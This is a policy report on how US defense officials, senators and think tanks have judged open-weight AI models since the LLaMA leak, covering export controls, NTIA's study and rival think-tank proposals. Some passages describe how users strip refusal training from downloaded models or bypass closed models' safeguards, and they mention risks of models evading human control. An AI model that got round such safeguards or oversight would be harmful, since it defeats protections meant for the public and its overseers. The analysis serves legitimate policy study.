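# How the national security establishment has viewed open-weight AI models since the Llama leak

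## What are open-weight models, and who makes up the national security establishment?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Since the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked in March 2023, US defense and security officials, and the contractors and researchers who work with them, have argued over whether open weights help the United States or its rivals more.

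### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model answers a request by converting the words into numbers and putting them through billions of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They begin as random values. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are saved as a set of files. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey that more than 30 governments and international bodies advised on. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and much of the dispute over open-weight models stems from that difference.

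Developers can release a model to varying degrees, from keeping it secret to publishing it in full. The scale below follows the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts the first four levels as closed. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
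| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, code and data, with conditions | Also study and rerun the training, within a licence's limits | BigScience's BLOOM |
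| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo |

People in Washington often say "open source" when they mean open weights, as Nextgov noted in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The difference matters for security. Open-source software comes with source code that programmers can read line by line, under a licence that puts few conditions on reuse. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run, test and change the model, but can learn only a little from the weights about why it behaves as it does, and cannot rebuild it without the training code and data. Meta releases Llama without its training code and under a restrictive licence, so most specialists do not call it open source.

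Open-source software tends to be more secure because many people check it. CFG, a European think tank, argues that this benefit does not carry over well to open-weight models, because users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can take back a release. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security acknowledged in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that open weights have some of the benefits of open-source software, but also described where the comparison fails.

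### What release changes

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, studied open-weight models for the White House and published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the search for software flaws and attacks on them, and evading human control. A model can meet this definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

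NTIA traced three consequences of releasing model weights publicly. One is that anyone can alter the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, or training it further on new data, which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. A hospital, for example, can fine-tune a model on medical notes. Users can also shrink a model to run on cheaper machines by rounding its weights to fewer digits (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning). And they can undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through an API, but the provider can screen inputs and outputs. These screens are separate from the weights, so a person running a downloaded copy can leave them off. A better defense is for developers to keep dangerous material out of the training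 data. Bengio and colleagues say this is ten times as effective as protections added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities.

Developers also cannot monitor or recall a model once they have published its weights. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can delete a file, which deters casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it. A developer who finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but one who finds a flaw in a published model can only post a new version and hope that users switch to it. A commentary from CNAS (2024), Withers's think tank, noted that a closed provider can, at least in theory, watch for harmful use, while the maker of a downloaded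 model cannot.

Finally, the model runs on whatever machines the user chooses. No request has to leave the building. (The largest models still need the kind of hardware that sits in data centers, so for them "the user's own machines" often means rented ones.)

That last property appeals to the military because classified networks do not connect to the public internet, so a model available only through a company's website is useless there. Lilt, a translation company that helps the US military analyze foreign intelligence, has to install its software on air-gapped government servers, which have no outside connection. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*, Lilt relied on its own models or open ones such as Llama and Google's Gemma because OpenAI's closed models worked only online. In February 2026, however, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the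 Defense Department's classified network, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), so the need for secrecy alone no longer forces the military to use open weights.

A second attraction, which has grown stronger, is that nobody can recall a published model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Commerce later reversed its decision. Such an order could not have disabled a copy of an open-weight model already on a customer's server.

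Security officials worry that rivals can benefit from open models in the same ways. A foreign intelligence unit can adapt an open model and use it without telling its maker, just as an American one can. NTIA pointed out that cheap models that work with poor connections also suit the armed forces of rival states, and that American developers would not know when those forces used them.

How seriously to take such worries depends partly on what the model is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to what closed models, earlier open-weight models and other tools such as search engines already pose. NTIA based its advice on marginal risk and turned the concept into a three-part test, which does not count a danger against open models if closed models pose it equally.

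### Why chips come into it

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and successive administrations have changed the restrictions several times. The controls are meant to limit China's computing power. Training a strong model takes many advanced chips, so a shortage should slow the development of AI with military uses. Open weights offer a way around the controls, because if an American company trains a model and publishes the weights, a Chinese laboratory gets a comparable model without having owned the chips to train it. NTIA raised this danger in 2024, but admitted that nobody knew how much American open models contributed to military research abroad. Open weights don't remove the need for chips entirely, since running a model for many users still takes a lot of them. The argument also holds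 only while the weights worth copying are American.

### The institutions

Of the agencies this report covers, the Defense Department is the biggest buyer and user of AI. President Trump renamed it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). In November 2026 its Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office oversees the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence work. The department also includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and Cyber Command, which carries out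 military operations on computer networks.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the companies that run things like power grids and pipelines defend their systems. It does not always get the same tools as its military counterparts. In April 2026, the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back because of its hacking ability, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

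The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls regulates exports of military technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports of goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, according to an article on model outputs in Just Security, a national security law journal. The Commerce Department also houses NTIA and the government's AI testing institute. It has more of the relevant offices than any other civilian body, and it is responsible for promoting American business. The White House has its own National Cyber Director and an Office of Science and Technology Policy.

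The national security establishment also includes defense contractors, which are part of what the Pentagon calls the defense industrial base, the companies and research bodies that supply the armed forces. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, is the contractor that appears most often in arguments about open weights. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Meta and other companies in an open letter against early restrictions, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have.

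The national security establishment also includes think tanks, which have no decision-making power but write much of the analysis that officials read. People move between them and government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are in Washington. RAND is a much larger research organization that does a good deal of its work under contract to the Pentagon. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University, and the Institute for Security and Technology is a nonprofit with roots in the San Francisco Bay Area.

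These bodies have no single view of open weights, and some are divided internally. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* warns that limits on open models could leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers and make its systems harder to maintain, while the 2024 CNAS commentary focuses on what developers cannot monitor. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command builds systems that can switch between models from any source, "just in case our operators want an open-source made-in-China model". Seven months later, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging it (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The White House sent conflicting signals on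 a single Tuesday in August 2026, when its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called for American open models that the whole world would prefer, and the White House told developers that its new security tests would not cover open-weight models.

### Turning points

- **March 2023:** The weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, spread across the public internet.
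- **October 2023:** President Biden signs the executive order that commissions a study of open weights.
- **July 2024:** NTIA, after receiving 332 public comments, advises monitoring open-weight models and finds too little evidence to justify restrictions.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes R1, which matches OpenAI's o1 on several tests, days after the Biden administration leaves published weights out of new export controls.
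- **July 2025:** President Trump releases his AI Action Plan, which treats leading American open models as a strategic asset.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **August 2026:** The White House excludes open-weight models from its voluntary testing of models that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **November 2026:** Reuters reports the plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

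## How did Washington's security officials react to the Llama leak?

The best-documented early reactions to the leak came from senators and outside experts, who worried mostly about fraud, spam and crime. The argument that open weights would help China came up at a Senate Armed Services hearing in April 2023, where nobody mentioned LLaMA.

### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, saying it wanted to democratize access to AI. It offered the weights to researchers, approving each request individually, rather than releasing the model as a public chatbot. On March 3, about a week after the first requests, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a torrent, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

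LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. On standard tests it matched or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* ranked it above every other language model then open to the public. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger closed model, eleven days after the leak.

Running LLaMA took some equipment but not a data center. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quoted a user who had the smallest version working by the next day in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what the best gaming cards held. Producing spam or disinformation with it was easy. Getting it to write malware or give instructions for explosives was harder because the user would first have to fine-tune it. CyberScoop judged, without a test, that this would take a fair amount of technical skill.

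Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no practical way to get the model, but malicious people who looked for it could find it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model was another gamble, because nobody knew everything these models could do. He expected such worries to push governments toward controlling both the models and the computers that train them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in closed models as well as a safety argument for them. A Meta spokesperson said the company's release strategy balanced responsibility and openness, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta would go on sharing its research openly.

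### The Armed Services hearing

On April 19, 2023, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee met to discuss how AI could improve military operations. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, who had earlier worked on the White House National Security Council, made an early and unusually direct version of the adversary access argument (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023).

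Senator Joe Manchin, the chairman, asked what Congress should do differently after regulating the internet too late. Matheny feared that people would use large models to develop cyber and biological weapons and to run disinformation campaigns. He said that some developers were now open-sourcing trained models and that the government needed to prevent that. He proposed a licensing system that would bar developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability "around the world, including to our competitors".

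Later in the hearing, Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government would use it to make companies report how they trained very large models and where those models went, and to stop them from open-sourcing any that adversaries could use maliciously. Matheny gave no example of a rival state using an open model, and seemed at least as worried about theft. Matheny thought a dangerous weapon was most likely to come from a model that someone had stolen from the United States or built with American chips.

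Josh Lospinoso, who runs Shift5, a company that sells cybersecurity for weapons systems, doubted that secrecy could last. Lospinoso recalled old disputes over encryption backdoors and said that once researchers have described an algorithm in papers and dissertations, the "cat is out of the bag". The United States should still try to guard its models, Lospinoso said, but that would only gain time, and the lasting advantage was military data that adversaries did not have.

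The two witnesses were closer than they sound, because Matheny also spoke of delay, saying that export controls on chips could at least slow China's access to computing power. They disagreed about how much a delay matters. Keeping weights private for a few months matters a great deal if models improve quickly and a few months' lead decides who can build a weapon or defend against it. If the knowledge spreads anyway and the lead brings little advantage, the restriction hurts American researchers more than it hurts China. Neither witness gave a figure for the delay, and no senator asked for one.

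Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, complained that the military could not use any of the leading language models on its secret and top-secret networks, and called this a "massive market failure". A model with downloadable weights would have been one way around the problem, as defense suppliers later argued, but Sankar did not discuss open release.

The senators at the hearing did not appear to see open release as a separate issue. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, asked whether a pause in AI development would let rivals overtake the United States, and all three witnesses thought a pause was impractical. Manchin asked the witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

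### The letter to Meta

The first official demand for an explanation came from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. On June 6, 2023, its leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Blumenthal also sat on the Armed Services Committee, but the letter dealt with consumer harm. It listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, and did not mention China, foreign armed forces or national security.

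The senators accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that outside researchers can find and help fix flaws in a model they can examine, and that competition suffers if a few companies hold all the expertise. They also acknowledged that criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed product, for malware and phishing. But they objected that abuse is harder to stop once a model is public.

To illustrate this, the senators described asking both models to write a note in the voice of someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The example shows that LLaMA had fewer safeguards, but not that it made fraud much easier, since a swindler can write such a note unaided. The senators had no evidence of large-scale harm from the leaked model. They cited its use to automate conversations on Tinder and the case of Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built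 from LLaMA and soon took offline because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

The senators were harsher about Meta's conduct. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and said Meta should have known that the weights would spread. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by June 15. Their questions included how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving access through an API or letting researchers run the model only on Meta's own systems. Another question was whether Meta had a policy for keeping a model private once it reached a certain size or became highly capable at particular tasks, which was the closest part of the letter to Matheny's idea of a threshold.

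VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI while Congress was considering regulation.

### Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on July 18, Meta released Llama 2 and let anyone download it for research and most commercial uses. Open release was now company policy. The model's acceptable use policy banned military use and espionage, but Meta had no technical way to enforce the ban.

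Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing a week later, on July 25. By then seven leading AI companies, including Meta, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal conceded that Meta had documented its safety work on Llama 2 better than on the first model, but he still suspected that business decisions were driving the company.

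Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, had long supported open source but wanted such releases to stop. He said that training a large model cost perhaps a hundred million dollars, but that anyone with a published model could cheaply adapt it to a new task, such as trolling. Only a few companies could afford the training, so governments could act at that stage, before the weights were public. Bengio wanted the government to define a dangerous system and have each future release checked against that definition.

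Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also had a commercial interest in closed models, as Clark did, but was more measured about current risks. He said that open models were good for science and that even the largest ones released so far carried "relatively limited" risks, but that the danger would come in two or three years if developers kept publishing more capable ones. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Current systems could fill in some of the steps missing from Google and textbooks, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, Amodei expected systems that could supply all the missing steps within two to three years. His forecast was about the best models in general, and he had no separate result for open ones.

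The strongest security argument against Llama 2, made by witnesses who opposed further releases, was about the models that would follow it. A test of marginal risk would have favored Meta in 2023, and Amodei came close to conceding this.

Meta's critics had also supplied some of the security arguments for a release like Llama 2, though none of them was defending it. Meserole had complained that after the leak, attackers had the model and most defenders did not. Publishing the weights removes that imbalance. Lospinoso thought secrecy would soon fail. Hawley, who had signed the letter to Zuckerberg, told the July hearing that the true nightmare was AI in the hands of two or three corporations and some governments. Open weights are one of the few things that work against that concentration, though Hawley did not say so.

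Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had visited China the month before, thought that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from its laboratories, which had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as American systems. But that also meant that a strong American model, free to download, could be more useful to a Chinese laboratory than its own work.

### Where the agencies were

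It is unclear whether any defense or intelligence agency took a public position on LLaMA in these months. No such position appears in the senators' letter, the transcripts of the April and July hearings, or the passage on open weights in the executive order that followed. This is weak evidence that the agencies were silent, because the witnesses at both hearings came from companies, universities and research organizations. The Senate Intelligence Committee's September hearing on AI had a similar panel, which included a political scientist, a CSIS fellow who also taught at a Marine Corps university, and Meta's Yann LeCun (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

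Pentagon officials testified about AI on March 15, twelve days after the leak, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers, DOD Officials Note Benefits of AI to Department's Information Networks* (2023) described a discussion of how AI could help secure the department's networks. A firm answer would require searching the agencies' speeches, press releases and testimony from March to October 2023.

One indirect sign of official concern is Amodei's testimony at the July hearing that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials on its biological weapons research, and that all of them had found it disquieting. He did not name their agencies, and the research was not specifically about open weights.

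### Section 4.6

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and report back with recommendations (Federal Register, 2023). Commerce had to ask about the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, and about the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research. It also had to ask which voluntary, regulatory or international measures could manage the risks while keeping the benefits. The order assigned this work to Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in consultation with the State Department.

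Biden did not explain in the order why open weights called for a study and not a rule, but he described both their benefits and their security risks as substantial, which may be part of the reason. He was willing to regulate elsewhere in the order, directing Commerce to make foreign resellers of American cloud computing verify the identity of their foreign customers, which is close to something Matheny had proposed in April. He also did not rule out limits on publishing models. The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on which models might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating those models, including their publication.

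The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model probably mattered too, since it covers only models that have dangerous abilities or could easily be given them. If Amodei was right about the models released by July, few or none of them met that standard, so a rule would have applied mainly to models that did not yet exist. The rule's scope would also have been hard to define. When NTIA asked for comments the following February, it said in its Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that there was no clear definition of "openness" or "wide availability".

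Section 4.6 does not mention the Defense Department, although other parts of the order assigned it work, such as testing whether AI could find flaws in military software. Commerce could consult other agencies as it saw fit, so the Pentagon was not guaranteed a role in the review.

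## Why did security think tanks disagree with each other?

President Biden's order called for a study of open weights, and over the next year researchers who advise security officials reached conflicting conclusions. Consultants to the State Department wanted the government to consider jail sentences for publishing the weights of powerful models. Caleb Withers of CNAS suggested encouraging American companies to publish models up to about the level China had reached. Keegan McBride, who also held a post at CNAS, warned that limiting American open models would give rivals much of the world's AI market. All accepted that developers give up some control when they publish weights, but they disagreed about which danger was worst and how far ahead the United States was.

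### A scale of risks

Zoë Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology thought "open" and "closed" were too crude as categories. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023), Brammer rated six risks at seven levels of access. Brammer based the ratings on six months of interviews, a survey and closed-door meetings with a working group that included AI developers. The last three columns of the table below cover downloadable models.

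| Risk | Closed | Paper only | Ordinary API | API with some view inside | Download with approval | Download by anyone | Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies cutting corners to keep up | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Abilities the developer did not foresee | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
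| Failure of rules and safeguards | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Models acting without human oversight | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the six risks reach their highest rating when a model is fully open. Brammer's best evidence was for malicious use, where researchers had removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The other ratings depend more on opinion. Brammer knew of no study that had found a model escaping human oversight, so the rating for that risk is the working group's best estimate. The rating in the first row is based on the assumption that one company's model will win most of the market. In that case, every rival has to beat the best free model to stay in business, and may skimp on safety to do it.

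The exception is bias, which Brammer rated highest for an ordinary API, because millions of people receive the model's answers and none of them can inspect it. Brammer rated the risk medium for a downloaded model, because fewer people run it and they can examine it, but they may keep using the uncorrected version. The lowest rating went to a model whose developer publishes only a paper about it, so the risk does not fall steadily as access widens.

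Brammer scored harms but not benefits, explaining that the project aimed to reduce harm. The ratings also leave out whether AI helps network defenders more than attackers, which Brammer's institute planned to study separately. One of the main security arguments for publishing weights is that it could equip defenders. A chart like this can show where the risks of openness lie but not whether they are worth taking.

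Brammer discussed the benefits in words, listing closer scrutiny of models and more competition among developers. Brammer argued that most of these benefits take time and effort from users, companies and regulators, while one person or a small group can do harm quickly. Vetted access and limits on use could also prevent a monopoly without releasing weights that can't be recalled. Brammer proposed no ban or size limit, and left the choice of remedies to the project's next phase. Brammer treated rival states as one of several kinds of malicious user and did not include chip controls in the ratings.

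### The Gladstone plan

Gladstone AI, a four-person contractor that gave government employees technical briefings on AI, made the toughest proposal. Its founders had been briefing officials since 2021 but kept hearing that the risks were another department's responsibility. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, finally took an interest. In October 2022 the bureau advertised for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract the next month, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*.

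In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) treated advanced AI much as that bureau treats weapons. They spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months and identified two catastrophic dangers, that someone would turn a powerful model into a weapon and that its makers would lose control of it. They measured safety by the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best in existence. Their sample rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions.

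That calculation no longer holds when weights are published, because anyone who can download a model has no need to train it. Harris and colleagues noted that AI spreads especially easily when models are openly available. According to TIME, they recommended that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. They also wanted Congress to ban training above a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

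Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told TIME that open source was "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and that the team had spent a long time looking for a way around the recommendation. They were persuaded because users can remove safeguards cheaply and a release cannot be undone. If a published model later proved dangerous, Harris said, "all you can do is just take the damage".

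The first page has a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. The department did not answer TIME's questions about the plan. The contract shows that one bureau wanted advice about AI, but not that anyone there wanted to jail people for publishing weights.

Gregory Allen, who directed AI research at CSIS, sympathized with the worry that open models make policy harder, but asked whether a ban would simply move open-source developers to Europe. France's Mistral was already publishing strong models, and an American law could not stop it. Harris and colleagues partly addressed this problem by proposing to extend the American rules to allies and eventually write them into international law. But that would take years, as they estimated one to three years for emergency measures and four or more for permanent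 domestic law.

They acknowledged a second difficulty with their plan. Limits on chips and training runs become less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Stopping the spread of AI altogether would therefore mean restricting papers as well as weights. They suggested that the new agency could look into blocking publication of research that improves efficiency, but conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

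### Two answers from CNAS

Withers, writing to NTIA in April 2024, was more concerned about China than about catastrophe. NTIA had asked how open weights could support American security. Withers replied that they do not help the United States more than anyone else, because foreign developers can run and build on the same models. Adversaries might even gain more, Withers argued, because countries with weaker models benefit more from borrowing, hostile users value a model that nobody monitors, and downloading a model gets around the chip controls.

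When the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in 2023, it cited dual-use foundation models among the advanced systems that justified the controls. Withers argued that publishing such a model could defeat the controls' purpose.

Withers also worried that a state could improve a downloaded model's hacking skills by fine-tuning it on private data. Models were not yet good at sophisticated attacks, partly because the public internet has few working examples of how experts write them, but a state might have its own collection. Evaluating only the published model would miss this danger, because the state would add the skill later. Withers therefore wanted the government to check regularly whether adversaries held such data.

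But Withers did not recommend keeping all models closed. Withers suggested that open American models might lead rivals to depend on them and neglect their own research, much as selling chips to China might. While the American lead lasted, the government could encourage companies to publish models near or slightly ahead of the Chinese equivalents and discourage them from publishing the most advanced ones. Withers called this "potentially attractive" but did not specify the details, including who would measure the Chinese level and what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Withers also listed benefits of open weights for research, customization and independence from a single supplier.

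A ceiling on weights would not cover some of the knowledge that developers share. Withers pointed out that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama to train their own models, which performed about as well. Developers can reveal a model's design by publishing either its weights or a paper, and Withers thought such insights could matter for longer than any one set of weights.

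McBride made the opposite case in Just Security that June and again in November. Just Security's *Open Source AI* warns of China owning the open models that other countries build on. Western governments had kept Chinese companies out of undersea cable projects, phone networks and the market for advanced chips. Those companies had responded by investing in open source, which no foreign government can cut off. McBride conceded that China had benefited to a debatable extent from Western open models, but thought that restricting them would not stop its progress. McBride argued that governments should instead buy more open-source AI, fund its development and sign agreements to cooperate on it. Otherwise, much of the world's infrastructure might come to run on models that embody an authoritarian state's values.

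Just Security's November essay, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, responded to alarm over a Reuters report. Reuters had reported on November 1 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this proved the need for a bill that could have stopped American companies from publishing weights. The essay sets out the critics' case before rejecting their conclusion. The adapted model dated from early 2023. By November, China had models that matched or beat the ones American companies had released, so McBride did not think its use of an old Llama model was a threat.

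McBride added that closing models would not keep them from China. Chinese companies could copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Alibaba's Qwen still sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. McBride argued that a government determined to prevent all such copying would eventually have to stop American AI from reaching the rest of the world. That overstates the case, since OpenAI had already begun blocking access from China while continuing to sell elsewhere, and distilling a model takes more work than downloading it.

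CNAS could publish both views because its fellows write under their own names, so someone citing "CNAS" on open weights in 2024 could have been citing either side. McBride was a university lecturer and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to Just Security's *Keegan McBride*, while Withers was on CNAS's staff. The essays first appeared in Just Security, and CNAS then listed them as commentary, as it does with much of what its affiliates publish elsewhere.

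Withers and McBride were closer than their conclusions suggest. In April, Withers wrote that the United States led its adversaries and tied the limit on releases to that lead. By November, McBride thought that China had caught up with the best American open models. If that was true, Withers's rule would have let Meta keep publishing roughly the same kind of models. They would still have disagreed about a model far ahead of anything in China. Withers would have discouraged its release, and McBride's essays offer no rule for such a case. Withers's limit would also have made McBride's goal harder to reach, because foreign developers have little reason to choose an American model that is barely better than a free Chinese one.

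After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the argument spread beyond security specialists. In *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), Third Way, a center-left Washington think tank, compared Llama to Android, the phone software that Google published for other manufacturers to use and that now runs most of the world's phones. Third Way hoped that American open models would spread in the same way. It also drew a comparison with encryption, which the government once resisted and later accepted. It conceded that criminals, hackers and foreign spies might use Llama, but said there were only a handful of known cases.

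The Android comparison can also support the opposing argument. Huawei, the Chinese company the United States has tried hardest to shut out, built its own phone operating system on Android. American openness gave Google worldwide influence, but it also gave a sanctioned rival a head start, which is close to what Withers feared.

### What each side assumed

RAND's position is hard to determine. Its president, Jason Matheny, asked senators in 2023 to stop developers from sharing the largest models freely, but RAND researchers reported in January 2024 that the language models they tested made no statistically significant difference to teams planning a biological attack. The entry below gives Matheny's own position.

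| Author | Threat | Time horizon | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matheny, RAND (2023) | Rivals and malicious groups obtain dangerous models by download or theft | None given | License large models and forbid open release above a threshold |
| Brammer, Institute for Security and Technology (2023) | Misuse by anyone, and developers losing control | Mostly the present | Controlled access, with specific rules to follow |
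| Harris and colleagues, Gladstone (2024) | AI used for mass-casualty attacks, or beyond human control | One to three years for emergency measures, four or more for new laws | Consider outlawing publication of powerful models' weights |
| Withers, CNAS (2024) | China gets round chip controls | As long as the American lead lasts | Encourage release up to about the Chinese level |
| McBride, CNAS (2024) | China supplies the open models on which the world depends | Already under way, with long-term effects | Government purchases, funding and agreements with allies |

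The remedies differ because they address different threats. If a single terrorist with a strong model could cause a catastrophe, it hardly matters whether China already has a similar one, so Harris and colleagues had reason to want a ban that covers everyone. Withers's ceiling depends on China being the main danger, because a model no better than China's own gives the Chinese government little. The ceiling would do nothing to stop a criminal who could not have built either model. McBride's remedy makes sense if influence over other countries matters more than what any one user does with the weights.

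These analysts also disagreed about how much Washington could control the spread of strong models. Harris and colleagues, Withers, and Matheny all wrote as if the strongest models would be American, so American rules could determine who got them. McBride assumed that other countries would publish strong models whatever the United States did. CSIS added that the Pentagon might lose suppliers, a risk neither side had discussed at length.

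None of them offered much evidence of how large the danger was. Brammer relied on opinions from a working group, and Harris and colleagues relied on interviews. Withers had a sound argument about chip controls but no estimate of how much American open weights had sped up Chinese work, and McBride thought the question was still debatable. They could all be right about how their chosen threats work but wrong about which matters most.

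### Who paid for the work

The think tanks' disclosed funders do not explain the split. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the Institute for Security and Technology's work on model access, and the State Department paid for the Gladstone plan. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety research, supported a separate CNAS report on computing power. None of these funders is an AI company. But project grants reveal little about a think tank's general funding, which can include corporate money.

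AI companies had more visible influence through the people researchers consulted. Brammer surveyed leading laboratories and met with developers, some of whom asked not to be named. Harris and colleagues spoke to staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Researchers therefore heard from both companies with a stake in open release and companies with a stake in closed models.

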